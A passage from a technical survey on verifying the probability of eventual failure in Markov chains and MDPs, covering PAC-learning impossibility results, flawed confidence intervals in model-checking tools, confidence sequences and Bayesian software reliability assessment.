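The method for the positive half turns a finitary formula into a reward that the agent can earn only within *H* steps, then applies an existing learning algorithm. That algorithm's bound on the number of samples grows with up to the fourth power of *H*. The construction also needs a finite automaton whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

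Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of existing learning methods on two environments. In the one described above, they lowered *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 and used up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a good policy rose steeply as *q* fell, at a rate they describe as exponential. The other environment gave similar results. Their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/*q*, from 16 to 1,609 samples over the same range of *q*.

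### The theorem about safety

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a related theorem in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, the agent never stops learning and produces a new policy after every step. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* for a class of goals if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it produces at most *N* policies that are not $\varepsilon$-optimal. *N* may depend on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the goal's description, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but not on the transition probabilities. They proved that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for the class of safety goals, which require a run to stay in safe states forever.

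We can picture the example as two rooms. The agent can stay in room A forever, or move to room B and stay there forever. In one environment, room A is safe and room B has a small chance of failure at each step. In another, the dangers are reversed. In a third, both rooms are safe. No policy is nearly optimal in both dangerous environments.

Suppose an algorithm did have such a bound *N*, with $\alpha$ = 0.1. Alur and colleagues consider its first 2*N* + 1 policies and make the danger so unlikely that the agent has a probability of at least 0.9 of not seeing it in that time. For *N* = 1,000, a failure probability of 0.00005 per step is small enough. In each of the two dangerous environments, the agent then has a probability of at least 0.8 of both seeing no danger and producing at most *N* policies that are bad for that environment. In the third environment, the agent sees the same things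 and produces the same policies at least as often, so each of these two outcomes has a probability of at least 0.8 there too. But every policy is bad for at least one of the dangerous environments, so more than *N* of the 2*N* + 1 policies must be bad for one of them. The two outcomes therefore can't happen together, which is a contradiction because their probabilities add up to more than 1.

This proof covers a particular safety goal, and Alur and colleagues say that a modified version covers goals of reaching a state. Yang and colleagues prove a more general theorem that classifies every LTL formula.

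### How the theorems relate to testing

None of this directly answers the tester's question, because learning an optimal policy and estimating a failure probability are different problems. If a system offers only one action in each state, every policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn, but estimating the failure probability is still impossible without further knowledge. An agent may also be able to choose the safer of two actions without knowing how safe either is. The argument about the safe and leaky systems is therefore not a special case of the learning theorems, although all of them use a transition so rare that nobody sees it.

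The proofs also make different assumptions about when sampling stops. In the pair of environments that Yang and colleagues use, an agent could keep sampling until it left the waiting state, which would take 1/*q* samples on average. It would then know the right action. Their proof rules out fixing the number of samples in advance, but not this strategy.

Waiting for a sign of danger doesn't work if there may never be one, as in the safe system and the environment with two safe rooms. Suppose an agent always eventually stops and produces a policy when both rooms are safe. Any policy it produces is bad for at least one of the dangerous environments, so in at least one of them, the agent must produce a bad policy at least half the time when it sees no danger. If the danger is small enough, its overall chance of producing a bad policy there is close to 1/2 or higher. The example of Alur and colleagues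 therefore also rules out guarantees for agents that choose when to stop.

The problem is easier if the tester does not have to stop. A tester who reports 0 until the system fails and 1 from then on will eventually be right about both the safe and the leaky system, but the tester of the safe system never finds out that 0 is the final answer. Alur and colleagues left open whether some algorithm *converges in the limit* for every LTL goal, meaning that the quality of its policies approaches the best possible with probability 1. Such a guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) pursues this kind of guarantee for goals that require an agent to reach a target.

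### Why a tiny change matters so much

All these results depend on the eventual-failure probability jumping from 0 to 1 as soon as *q* is positive. Even a precise estimate of *q* is therefore of little use unless it can exclude every positive value.

Alur and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work by Littman and others, in which this jump ruins a plan. One action keeps the system safe forever, and the other leads to certain failure. If two probabilities in the agent's model are off by a tiny amount, the safe action appears certain to fail eventually, while the other appears to have a small chance of staying safe forever. The best policy according to the model is therefore certain to fail in the real system.

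A deadline, whether fixed or random, removes the jump. Suppose a failure counts only if it happens before a random end date, which arrives with probability 0.001 at each step. A leaky system with a *q* of one in a million then fails before that date with a probability of about 0.1 per cent, close to the safe system's 0. Yang and colleagues mention a version of temporal logic that uses such random time limits. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general positive result for goals without such jumps. Roughly, these are goals for which a long enough beginning of a run determines its value to any chosen precision.

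Learning algorithms often use *discounted* rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. Discounting also removes the jump but changes the goal. According to Alur and colleagues, several methods find the best policy for the original LTL goal if the discounting is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice people choose a default value and hope it is sufficient. The stopping probability in weighted stopping raises the same problem.

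### A known time horizon

Several guarantees hold again given a bound on how late the important events can happen. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) had already used such a bound, a finite horizon *T*. They seek a policy whose probability of succeeding within *T* steps is close to the best probability of ever succeeding. The number of samples grows polynomially with *T*, the size of the model, the size of the automaton for the goal, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\alpha$.

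The agent in their method counts a state as *known* once it has visited the state often enough to estimate its transitions. It treats all other states as a single unknown state and plans *T* steps ahead. The plan either gives the agent a good chance of success or takes it to an unknown state, which it then learns more about. A robot exploring unfamiliar terrain, for example, would learn how each kind of ground affects its movements.

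Alur and colleagues note that the method also assumes the tester knows the graph, meaning which transitions have a positive probability. A tester who knows the graph of a fixed system can already get a valid bound through graph-based stopping. In that case, *T* only limits how long the runs take.

Yang and colleagues say that *T* is generally unknown. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the *mixing time* and notes that any bound on it set in advance grows exponentially with the size of the model.

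### A known recurrence time

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm that doesn't need the graph. The paper defines the *$\varepsilon$-recurrence time* of a Markov chain as the smallest *T* such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of length *T* visits every state of some closed component twice. For an MDP, it is the largest such time over all policies that choose actions based only on the current state.

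In their method for a fixed chain, the tester simulates runs of length *T*, builds the graph of each run and checks whether the closed component in that graph satisfies the property. Cutting the runs off at *T* introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the usual sample-size formula limits the sampling error to another $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, 18,445 runs give an estimate within 0.02 of the true value with 95% confidence.

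The tester can bound the probability of eventual failure without seeing the states. If failure is treated as permanent, a run that fails only after step *T* cannot have entered any closed component by then, and the probability of not having entered one is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability of eventual failure is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ above the probability of failure within *T* steps, for both the hidden countdown and the leaky system.

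Perez and colleagues also show how to calculate a limit on *T* from the number of states *N* and $p_{\min}$:

$$T\le 2N\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln(1-p_{\min}^N)}.$$

With 10 states, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is about a trillion steps, and it grows exponentially like earlier bounds of this kind. It also fails when nothing is random. With a $p_{\min}$ of 1, the formula gives 0, although a visible countdown from *K* takes more than *K* steps to settle.

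For MDPs, the algorithm by Perez and colleagues assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to success, which encourages the agent to try it. The algorithm stops once it has tried every action that matters within *T* steps often enough, and its policy is then within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The number of samples is polynomial but large. One test used a grid world with 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and $\alpha$ = 0.1. With these settings, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal, so they suspect that far fewer samples would be enough. The required number grows with the square of *T*, so a system that takes billions of steps to settle would need an impractical number of samples.

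### A known distance to the goal

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, base their guarantees on the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it. A simple calculation shows why such a number helps a tester. Let failure be the goal and let *D* be an upper limit on this average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction *D*/*T* of the failing runs take more than *T* steps to fail. If *y* is the probability of failure within *T* steps, the eventual-failure probability *x* satisfies

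$$x\le\frac{y}{1-D/T}.$$

Suppose *D* is 1,000 and the tester simulates 299 runs of 100,000 steps each without a failure. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, *y* is at most 1 per cent and *x* is at most 1.01 per cent.

A sample of short runs contains only early failures, so estimating *D* from those failures can make the estimate too low. In the corridor chain, 10 per cent of runs fail at step 1 and 40 per cent at step 1,001, so the true average among runs that fail is 801 steps. A tester with a cut-off of 200 steps would see failures only at step 1 and estimate *D* as 1.

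### Whether the runs can supply the missing number

The horizon, the recurrence time and the distance differ enormously between systems that look alike:

| Quantity | Safe system | Leaky system, *q* = 10⁻¹⁰ | Hidden countdown from *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until all but 1 per cent of eventual failures have happened | 0 | 46 billion | *K* |
| Recurrence time for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 | 1 | 46 billion | *K* + 1 |
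| Average steps to failure among failing runs | no failing runs | 10 billion | *K* |

Runs alone can't give a useful upper limit on any of them. Suppose a tester could use only runs to obtain a limit that was correct with 97.5 per cent confidence on every system, and then use that limit to bound the eventual-failure probability, again with 97.5 per cent confidence. The combined method would be valid with 95 per cent confidence. By the proof about the safe and leaky systems, it would have to report 1 for the safe system at least 95 per cent of the time. The limit on *T* or *D* would therefore almost always have to be infinite or too large to use.

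The same reasoning applies to $p_{\min}$ when the states are visible, and to any other number that would allow a bound below 1. A tester can derive one such number from another, as Perez and colleagues do with the recurrence time, but at least one has to come from the system's design, its source code or the physics behind it.

Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* uses the expected conditional distance for games in which players take turns. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* instead restricts the environments. A *maximal end component* (MEC) is a largest possible set of states in which an agent can stay for ever by choosing suitable actions. If the only MECs are final states that a tester can recognise, every run eventually ends with a known result, so the tester can wait for it. A safe system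 that keeps working doesn't meet this condition, because a run can stay in its working state for ever.

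## 2024–2026: errors found in the statistics and the methods that replace them

A tester who classifies every run correctly can still report a wrong bound. Suppose a system eventually fails with probability 0.001, and the tester simulates 1,000 runs with graph-based stopping, so every run ends with a correct 0 or 1. The textbook interval for 95 per cent confidence, named after Wald, is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

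The probability that none of the 1000 runs fails is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. Then $\hat p$ is 0, the interval shrinks to the single point 0, and the tester reports with supposed 95 per cent confidence that the system never fails. For the same data, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0 to 0.37 per cent and contains the true value of 0.1 per cent.

A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals, over many repetitions, that contain the true value. Budde and colleagues point out that many popular intervals reach the stated coverage only on average over all possible true probabilities. The Wald interval falls furthest short when the true probability is near 0 or 1, as it is for a rare failure.

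### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven tools. A tester can either fix the number of runs and accept whatever interval results, or fix the interval's half-width and let the program stop once it has enough runs.

| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Fixed half-width |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | none found |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
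| FIG | Wilson | sequential Student's *t* |
| HYPEG | none found | sequential Student's *t* |
| MODES, earlier version | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | none found | Chow-Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's *t* | sequential Student's *t* |
| SBIP | normal (Wald) | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | none found | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | sequential Clopper-Pearson |

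Five of the eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs use a sound method, but only two of the ten that accept a fixed half-width do. Both of those use the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. The Wilson, Student's *t* and Wald intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. Chen's method has never failed a test, but nobody has fully proved it sound.

The last entry in the table, a sequential Clopper-Pearson procedure, is unsound for a different reason. It recalculates a sound interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. These intervals are narrowest when few runs have failed, so the procedure tends to stop after a stretch with unusually few failures. For 90 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.05, it stops after 29 runs if none fails. When the true probability of failure is low, the procedure therefore tends to underestimate it.

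The coverage of intervals on probabilities can be calculated without simulation. With 50 runs, there are only 51 possible counts of failures. For a given true probability, Budde and colleagues calculated the chance of each count and added up the chances of those whose interval contained that probability. At a stated level of 90 per cent, the Okamoto bound's coverage was always above 98 per cent. The coverage of the Wald interval and several of the sequential methods fell below 90 per cent for many true probabilities.

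They recommend Clopper-Pearson in both settings. If the tester has fixed the half-width, the program should first calculate how many runs would be enough in the worst case, when half of them fail, and then make exactly that many. For 90 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.05 this takes 290 runs, compared with 600 under the Okamoto bound. A tester can also spend part of $\alpha$ on a rough first estimate and use it to choose the size of the main sample. (Mistakes are easy to make here. In the conference version of their own paper, two of the inequalities for the Okamoto bound point the wrong way.)

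This advice assumes that the 0s and 1s are correct. Their own tool ensures this by assuming that every closed component is a single state. It therefore needs neither the memory for candidate detection nor a share of $\alpha$ to cover detection mistakes. The assumption excludes, for example, a server that alternates forever between "idle" and "busy" without failing, because the server never reaches a state that ends the run.

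### Costs with no upper limit

A tester may want to know the average cost of a run as well as the probability of failure. If the cost accumulates until the run reaches a goal, it may have no upper limit. For example, if someone pays 1 per toss of a fair coin until it shows heads, the average cost is 2, but the cost of a single run can be any positive whole number.

Runs alone can't give an upper bound on such an average. An event with probability one in ten million and a value of 20 million would raise the average from 2 to 4, and 18,445 runs would miss it 99.8 per cent of the time. Budde and colleagues tested a similar case with an average of 1 and an outcome that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run. With 500 runs, the usual 95 per cent interval covered the true average only about 39 per cent of the time, which is also the chance of seeing the rare outcome at least once.

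Their theoretical answer is a *bounding set*, a set of runs whose costs have an upper limit and outside which the remaining runs contribute less than some small amount to the average. For a finite chain that reaches the goal with probability 1, the runs that arrive within *q* blocks of *N* steps form such a set if *q* is large enough. If each state costs at most $r_{\max}$, the other runs contribute at most

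$$N\,r_{\max}\,(1-p_{\min}^N)^q\,\frac{q\,p_{\min}^N+1}{p_{\min}^N}.$$

This expression goes to zero as *q* grows, so anyone who knows limits on *N*, $p_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ can compute a sound upper bound, but doing so isn't practical. With 5 states, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.05, a maximum cost of 1 per state and an allowed remainder of 1, *q* must be about 63 million. (The paper gives a figure above 100 million, from a looser version of the formula.) The total cost of a run in the set can then exceed 300 million, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ runs to estimate the average to within 1.

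A lower bound is much easier. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the observed share of runs costing at most *c* is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ of the true share for every *c* at once. For 1,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. To find the lowest average the margin allows, the tester sets the costs of the costliest 4.3 per cent of runs to 0 and averages all the runs. In the coin example, this typically gives a lower bound of about 1.72 with 1,000 runs and 1.91 with 18,445. The bound converges to the true average, but the tester never learns how close it is. On 44 test cases, ten times as many runs reduced the remaining gap by a factor of 2.6 on average.

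The unsound methods also fail on realistic models. Budde and colleagues tested the methods on the same 44 cases, with a limit on the number of steps, and repeated each experiment 5,000 times at a stated confidence level of 95 per cent. Coverage was below 95 per cent by a statistically significant amount in 10 cases for the normal interval and in 16 for the Chow-Robbins procedure, whose lowest coverage was 72.3 per cent. Coverage never fell short with Hoeffding's inequality or DKW. But when the tester fixed the half-width, Hoeffding's inequality needed so many runs that 39 of the 44 cases timed out.

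A tester who can't bound the average from above may still be able to bound a percentile. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this with the DKW band. On a model with 17 billion states, 1,000 runs placed the average cost between 11.82 and infinity, and the 30th percentile between 10 and 11. High percentiles need more runs, because the band's margin of 4.3 percentage points here gives no upper limit for percentiles above the 95.7th. The paper also gives two-sided bounds on *conditional value-at-risk*, which it defines as an average over the lowest outcomes. An average over the highest costs, which matters for catastrophes, would lack an upper bound, as the ordinary average does.

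### Systems in which someone makes choices

An operator, scheduler or attacker may choose the actions in a Markov decision process (MDP), so the probability of eventual failure depends on the policy. A cautious tester wants an upper bound on this probability that holds for the worst policy.

Simulating random choices doesn't give the worst-case probability of failure. Suppose an attacker must pick the one harmful action out of ten, five times in a row, to cause a failure. Random choices do this in one run in 100,000, while a competent attacker always does. Testing every policy is also impractical, since 30 states with two actions each allow more than a billion policies.

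Most methods therefore estimate the individual transition probabilities and calculate the worst case from them. Kueffner and colleagues describe the common pattern as a three-step loop. The tester samples runs, infers a confidence interval for each transition probability, and solves for the lowest and highest values that fit all the intervals. If these bounds are too far apart, the tester repeats the loop with more data.

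In the three-way chain, for instance, suppose the data place the probability of moving to the goal between 0.09 and 0.11, and the probability of moving to the dead state between 0.49 and 0.51. The probability of ever reaching the goal is the first number divided by the sum of the two, so it lies between 0.09/0.60 = 0.15 and 0.11/0.60 ≈ 0.183. The true value is 1/6. If there are several actions, the solver also picks the most dangerous one in each state.

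The graph is still essential. Without it, the interval for an unseen transition from the dead state to the goal would include positive values, any of which would raise the upper bound to 1. The loop therefore usually assumes a *grey box* setting, in which the tester knows which transitions exist but not how likely they are.

In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) presented two algorithms, one that uses full knowledge of the model but explores only parts of it, and one that can only sample. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the sampling algorithm needs an upper limit on the number of actions, a lower bound on the transition probabilities, and a way to recognise the goal and see which actions are available. It collects many samples for each state and action before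 trying to update its estimate, and accepts the update only if the value changes by more than a set margin.

Obtaining the guarantee took too long to be practical. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* reports that previous approaches would run for longer than the age of the universe even with a handful of states. Its own version of the loop often gave reasonably precise bounds within minutes, and later papers followed the same pattern.

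### Why the same confidence level can't be used twice

Kueffner and colleagues found that most of these later papers give every round of the loop the full error allowance $\alpha$. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If a tester calculates one interval from *n* samples and another from 2*n*, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 8 per cent for large samples. With ten intervals calculated at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance is about 19 per cent, and if the tester keeps calculating them forever, it is 1. The last result follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which an average of random samples differs from its true value by more than any fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ infinitely often.

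But the loop reports only its last interval, so the other intervals matter only if the stopping rule tends to select ones that miss the true value. The guarantee still holds for a loop that stops once a single Hoeffding interval is narrow enough, because the interval's width depends only on the number of samples and the loop therefore always stops at the same sample size.

The counterexample by Kueffner and colleagues shows what can happen when several estimates combine. The start state leads to a middle state with probability *p* and otherwise to a dead state, and the middle state always leads to the goal. The value is therefore *p*. Suppose the tester samples the first step again and again, but the second so rarely that its interval is still 0 to 1. If the interval for the first step runs from *L* to *U*, the bounds on the value are 0 × *L* = 0 and 1 × *U* = *U*. Now suppose the tester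 has asked for bounds less than *p* apart. The loop stops as soon as *U* is below *p*, which is exactly when the interval for the first step is wrong. Sooner or later this happens with probability 1, so the reported upper bound is always too low. (The labels of the two steps change places partway through the published example, but the argument works when read this way.)

A program given the graph would detect that the second step is certain. Kueffner and colleagues reply that making that step slightly less than certain removes this workaround. The example is still contrived, because the requested precision has to equal the unknown value and the sampling has to neglect one state.

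The actual error can also take a very long time to exceed the nominal error. For *p* = 1/2, a nominal error of 5 per cent and a check after every sample, a rough calculation suggests that the actual error passes 5 per cent after about 100,000 samples and reaches 50 per cent only after more than 10⁴⁰. For *p* = 0.1, the Hoeffding interval is so wide that the error is still below 0.01 per cent after a million samples. This is consistent with the paper, which reports no case in which an existing implementation with the Hoeffding bound failed reliably and attributes this to how conservative the bound is.

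The problem matters more in practice when the intervals are tighter. Frey showed in 2010 that the sequential Clopper-Pearson procedure is unsound for some settings, and coverage calculations by Budde and colleagues confirm this. The disputed proofs rely only on each interval being valid at a fixed sample size, which is also true of Clopper-Pearson intervals. Since estimating one probability can be modelled as a very simple MDP, the proofs would imply that the sequential Clopper-Pearson procedure is sound, so they can't be right. The published results based on Hoeffding's inequality may well be correct, but they need a different proof.

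Kueffner and colleagues name six papers whose proofs fail in this way, including work by Agarwal and colleagues on long-run averages, by Suilen and colleagues on learning MDPs, and by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi on temporal logic goals. The last may deserve a separate check, because Perez and colleagues calculate in advance how often to sample each action, so the sample size doesn't depend on whether the result looks precise. Their method for a fixed chain, with its 18,445 runs, doesn't repeat the loop.

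They exempt only one paper on their list, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, which divides the allowance among the rounds. Its proof is sound in this respect, but its original program had a bug and did not divide the allowance properly.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The simplest repair is to give round *i* an allowance of $\alpha/2^i$, as candidate detection does with $\delta$ for successive candidates. But this uses up the allowance too fast. If every round adds 100 samples, the Hoeffding half-width in round *i* is

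$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)+i\ln 2}{200\,i}},$$

which never falls below $\sqrt{\ln 2/200}$, or about 0.059. A tester who wants a half-width of 0.05 would sample for ever. The intervals do converge if each round doubles the sample, or if the allowance shrinks only in proportion to $1/i^2$.

A better repair is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ with

$$\Pr(p\in I_n\text{ for every }n)\ge1-\alpha.$$

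In a confidence sequence, the probability $1-\alpha$ applies to all the intervals $I_n$ being right together, whereas for ordinary intervals it applies to each $I_n$ separately. The tester can therefore look at the data after every sample and stop for any reason without invalidating the guarantee.

One construction uses the same betting argument as the monitor for certificates. For each candidate value *q*, an imaginary gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets that *q* is wrong. Before each run, the gambler uses the earlier runs to predict the chance of failure. After the run, the wealth is multiplied by the predicted probability of the outcome, divided by its probability under *q*. If *q* is the true value, the wealth doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The interval contains every *q* for which the wealth has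 stayed below $1/\alpha$.

Suppose the gambler predicts a failure with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after *k* failures in *n* runs. After *n* runs without any failure, the wealth against *q* is

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)(1-q)^n}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the tester can rule out every *q* for which this is at least 20. After 299 runs the upper limit on *q* is 2.9 per cent, whereas a tester who had fixed the number of runs in advance could claim 1 per cent. A tester who is free to stop at any time needs 984 runs to reach 1 per cent, though a gambler who expected failures to be rare from the start would need fewer.

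Kueffner and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among all state-action pairs and maintain a confidence sequence for each pair. Every new sample can immediately improve the bounds and guide the choice of the next action, so they no longer need separate rounds. Their best method, ValueTest, also uses a betting test on the whole distribution of next states to bound the average value after the step directly, without estimating each transition probability separately.

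### The fifty-fold saving

Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. They compared 20 methods in 320 combinations of model and method, averaging ten repetitions of each, with a time limit of 120 seconds. Each method's score is the geometric mean of its sample count divided by the best method's sample count on the same model.

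The figure of 50 is the 2019 method's score relative to whichever method was best on each model. ValueTest scored 1.3, so it was about 38 times as sample-efficient as the 2019 method. On a model of a network protocol with 1,038 states, ValueTest used about 21,000 samples and the 2019 method used about 390,000.

Part of this is due to batch size rather than better intervals. The 2019 method collects runs in batches of at least 100,000, even when a few thousand would be enough. A statistically similar version with much smaller batches scored 22, and the best version of the old loop scored 5.9. The tasks were also undemanding. Most used 90 per cent confidence, and the requested precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9. The benchmark shows that the new methods need relatively few samples at this level, but it doesn't test how many they need to show that a failure is extremely rare.

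### Learning the graph first

These experiments assume the grey box setting. A tester who knows only $p_{\min}$ can first learn the graph, for example with half of $\alpha$. For each state and action, the tester calculates a lower confidence limit on the probability of every next state seen so far. Once these limits add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$, no further transition is possible, because it would need a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. When this is true of every state and action encountered, the tester has the graph and can use the rest of $\alpha$ for the loop.

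The test that sums separate limits can need many visits. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, a state has two equally likely successors, and the tester allows an error of 0.001. The limits add up to more than 0.99 only after over 100,000 visits. A direct count needs only 1,146 visits to have seen every successor, within the same allowed error, because there can be at most 100 successors and *n* visits miss any given one with probability at most $0.99^n$.

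If the number of states is unknown, Kueffner and colleagues suggest reserving half of the allowance for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on. The tester must also be able to see the current state and every available action, since one overlooked action could let an attacker always bring down an otherwise safe system.

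## Estimating the risk of catastrophe over a long deployment

A tester can run a simulation as many times as time allows. For a real system, such as an aircraft's flight computer, the only statistical evidence may be a record of hours without a catastrophe. Two papers from 1993 showed that such a record can prove little about how much longer the system will keep working.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. If the computer just meets this requirement and fails at a constant rate, its first failure comes after $10^{10}$ hours on average. A tester would wait about 1.14 million years for it with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Even then, one failure gives only a rough estimate of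 the rate. A test without any failures would have to be three times as long to establish the required rate with 95 per cent confidence.

*Reliability growth models* extrapolate from the failures seen while programmers find and remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers worked through six bugs. A computer that handles ten inputs per second needs this chance to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

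Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why anyone would ask for such reliability. At $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. They then asked what a failure-free record implies about the future. Suppose the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant but unknown, and every value seems equally likely before the test. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

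$$R(t)=\int_0^\infty t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. To claim an even chance of surviving another billion hours, someone would have to watch it work for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. A stronger claim has to come from prior knowledge. An observer who predicts a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

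### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few experts can justify one for new software. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the parts of the prior that an assessor can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction among all those consistent with these parts.

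In Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the only input is *P*, the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. Fault-free software never fails in this way, however long it runs. The worst prior turns out to put all the remaining probability, 1 − *P*, on a single chance of failure *q* per demand. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another *m* is then

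$$\frac{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n+m}}{P+(1-P)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

If *q* is large, the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If *q* is tiny, the fault will probably cause no trouble during the next *m* demands. The worst value lies in between. For *m* = *n*, let $y=(1-q)^n$ be the chance that a faulty system passes the test. The expression becomes

$$\frac{P+(1-P)y^2}{P+(1-P)y},$$

which is smallest at $y=\sqrt P/(1+\sqrt P)$, where it equals

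$$\frac{2\sqrt P}{1+\sqrt P}.$$

An assessor with *P* = 0.5 can therefore claim at least an 82.8 per cent chance that the system will survive as long again, and one with *P* = 0.9 can claim at least 97.4 per cent. For the second assessor, the worst case is a fault that had a 49 per cent chance of causing no failure during the test. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another, so the assessor has to find the worst *q* again for each new horizon.

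The value of *P* is hard to justify. An assessor might base it on earlier products that the same organisation developed in the same way. If the assessor starts from ignorance and all *n* earlier products succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of success of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes would give 0.9. But the assessor would have to know that all eight products were free of faults, and a long record without failures doesn't prove this.

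### From a million hours to for ever

Suppose a system has run for a million hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of this is $e^{-10^6\lambda}$, which equals 5 per cent when the rate is about three failures per million hours. That rate is therefore the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, and the corresponding limit on the probability of failure in the next *h* hours is $1-0.05^{h/10^6}$. The table compares this limit with the two Bayesian predictions.

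| Next period | Constant rate, 95% upper limit | All rates equally likely beforehand | Worst case with *P* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 hours | 25.9% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 million hours | 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 10 million hours | over 99.99% | 90.9% | 7.3% |
| For ever | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Unless the assessor has some prior confidence that the rate is exactly zero, the record gives no useful limit on the probability of eventual failure. If that confidence is *P* = 0.9, the limit is 10 per cent, which is just the doubt the assessor had before the test. Another billion hours without a failure would not lower it, because the worst case would then be a fault too rare for the longer test to reveal. This is the Bayesian form of the argument about the safe and leaky systems.

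The test does help if the assessor knows that any fault would cause failures at some minimum rate. Suppose every possible fault causes at least one failure per 100,000 hours on average. A faulty system would survive the million hours with probability at most $e^{-10}$. With *P* = 0.9, the probability that the system still has a fault, and so will eventually fail, drops to about one in 200,000. This minimum rate plays the same role as the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$. Strigini and Povyakalo note that an assessor can't usually establish one, because it is hard to show by experiment that a very unlikely event is impossible.

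Sometimes the assessor should rule out a failure rate of zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) assumes that the failure rate of autonomous vehicles cannot be lower than the best that current technology could achieve, which is above zero. If that minimum persists, a failure is certain to happen eventually, so only claims about a limited period make sense.

All these calculations also treat the hours or demands as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that if the assessor doubts this, conservative confidence in a reliability target can rise and then fall towards zero as failure-free tests accumulate. This may be because a tester would also see a long series of successes if each test were nearly a copy of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly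 Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the system may be free of faults, failure-free tests can no longer reduce confidence, but confidence approaches a ceiling below 100 per cent.

### When the risk falls over time

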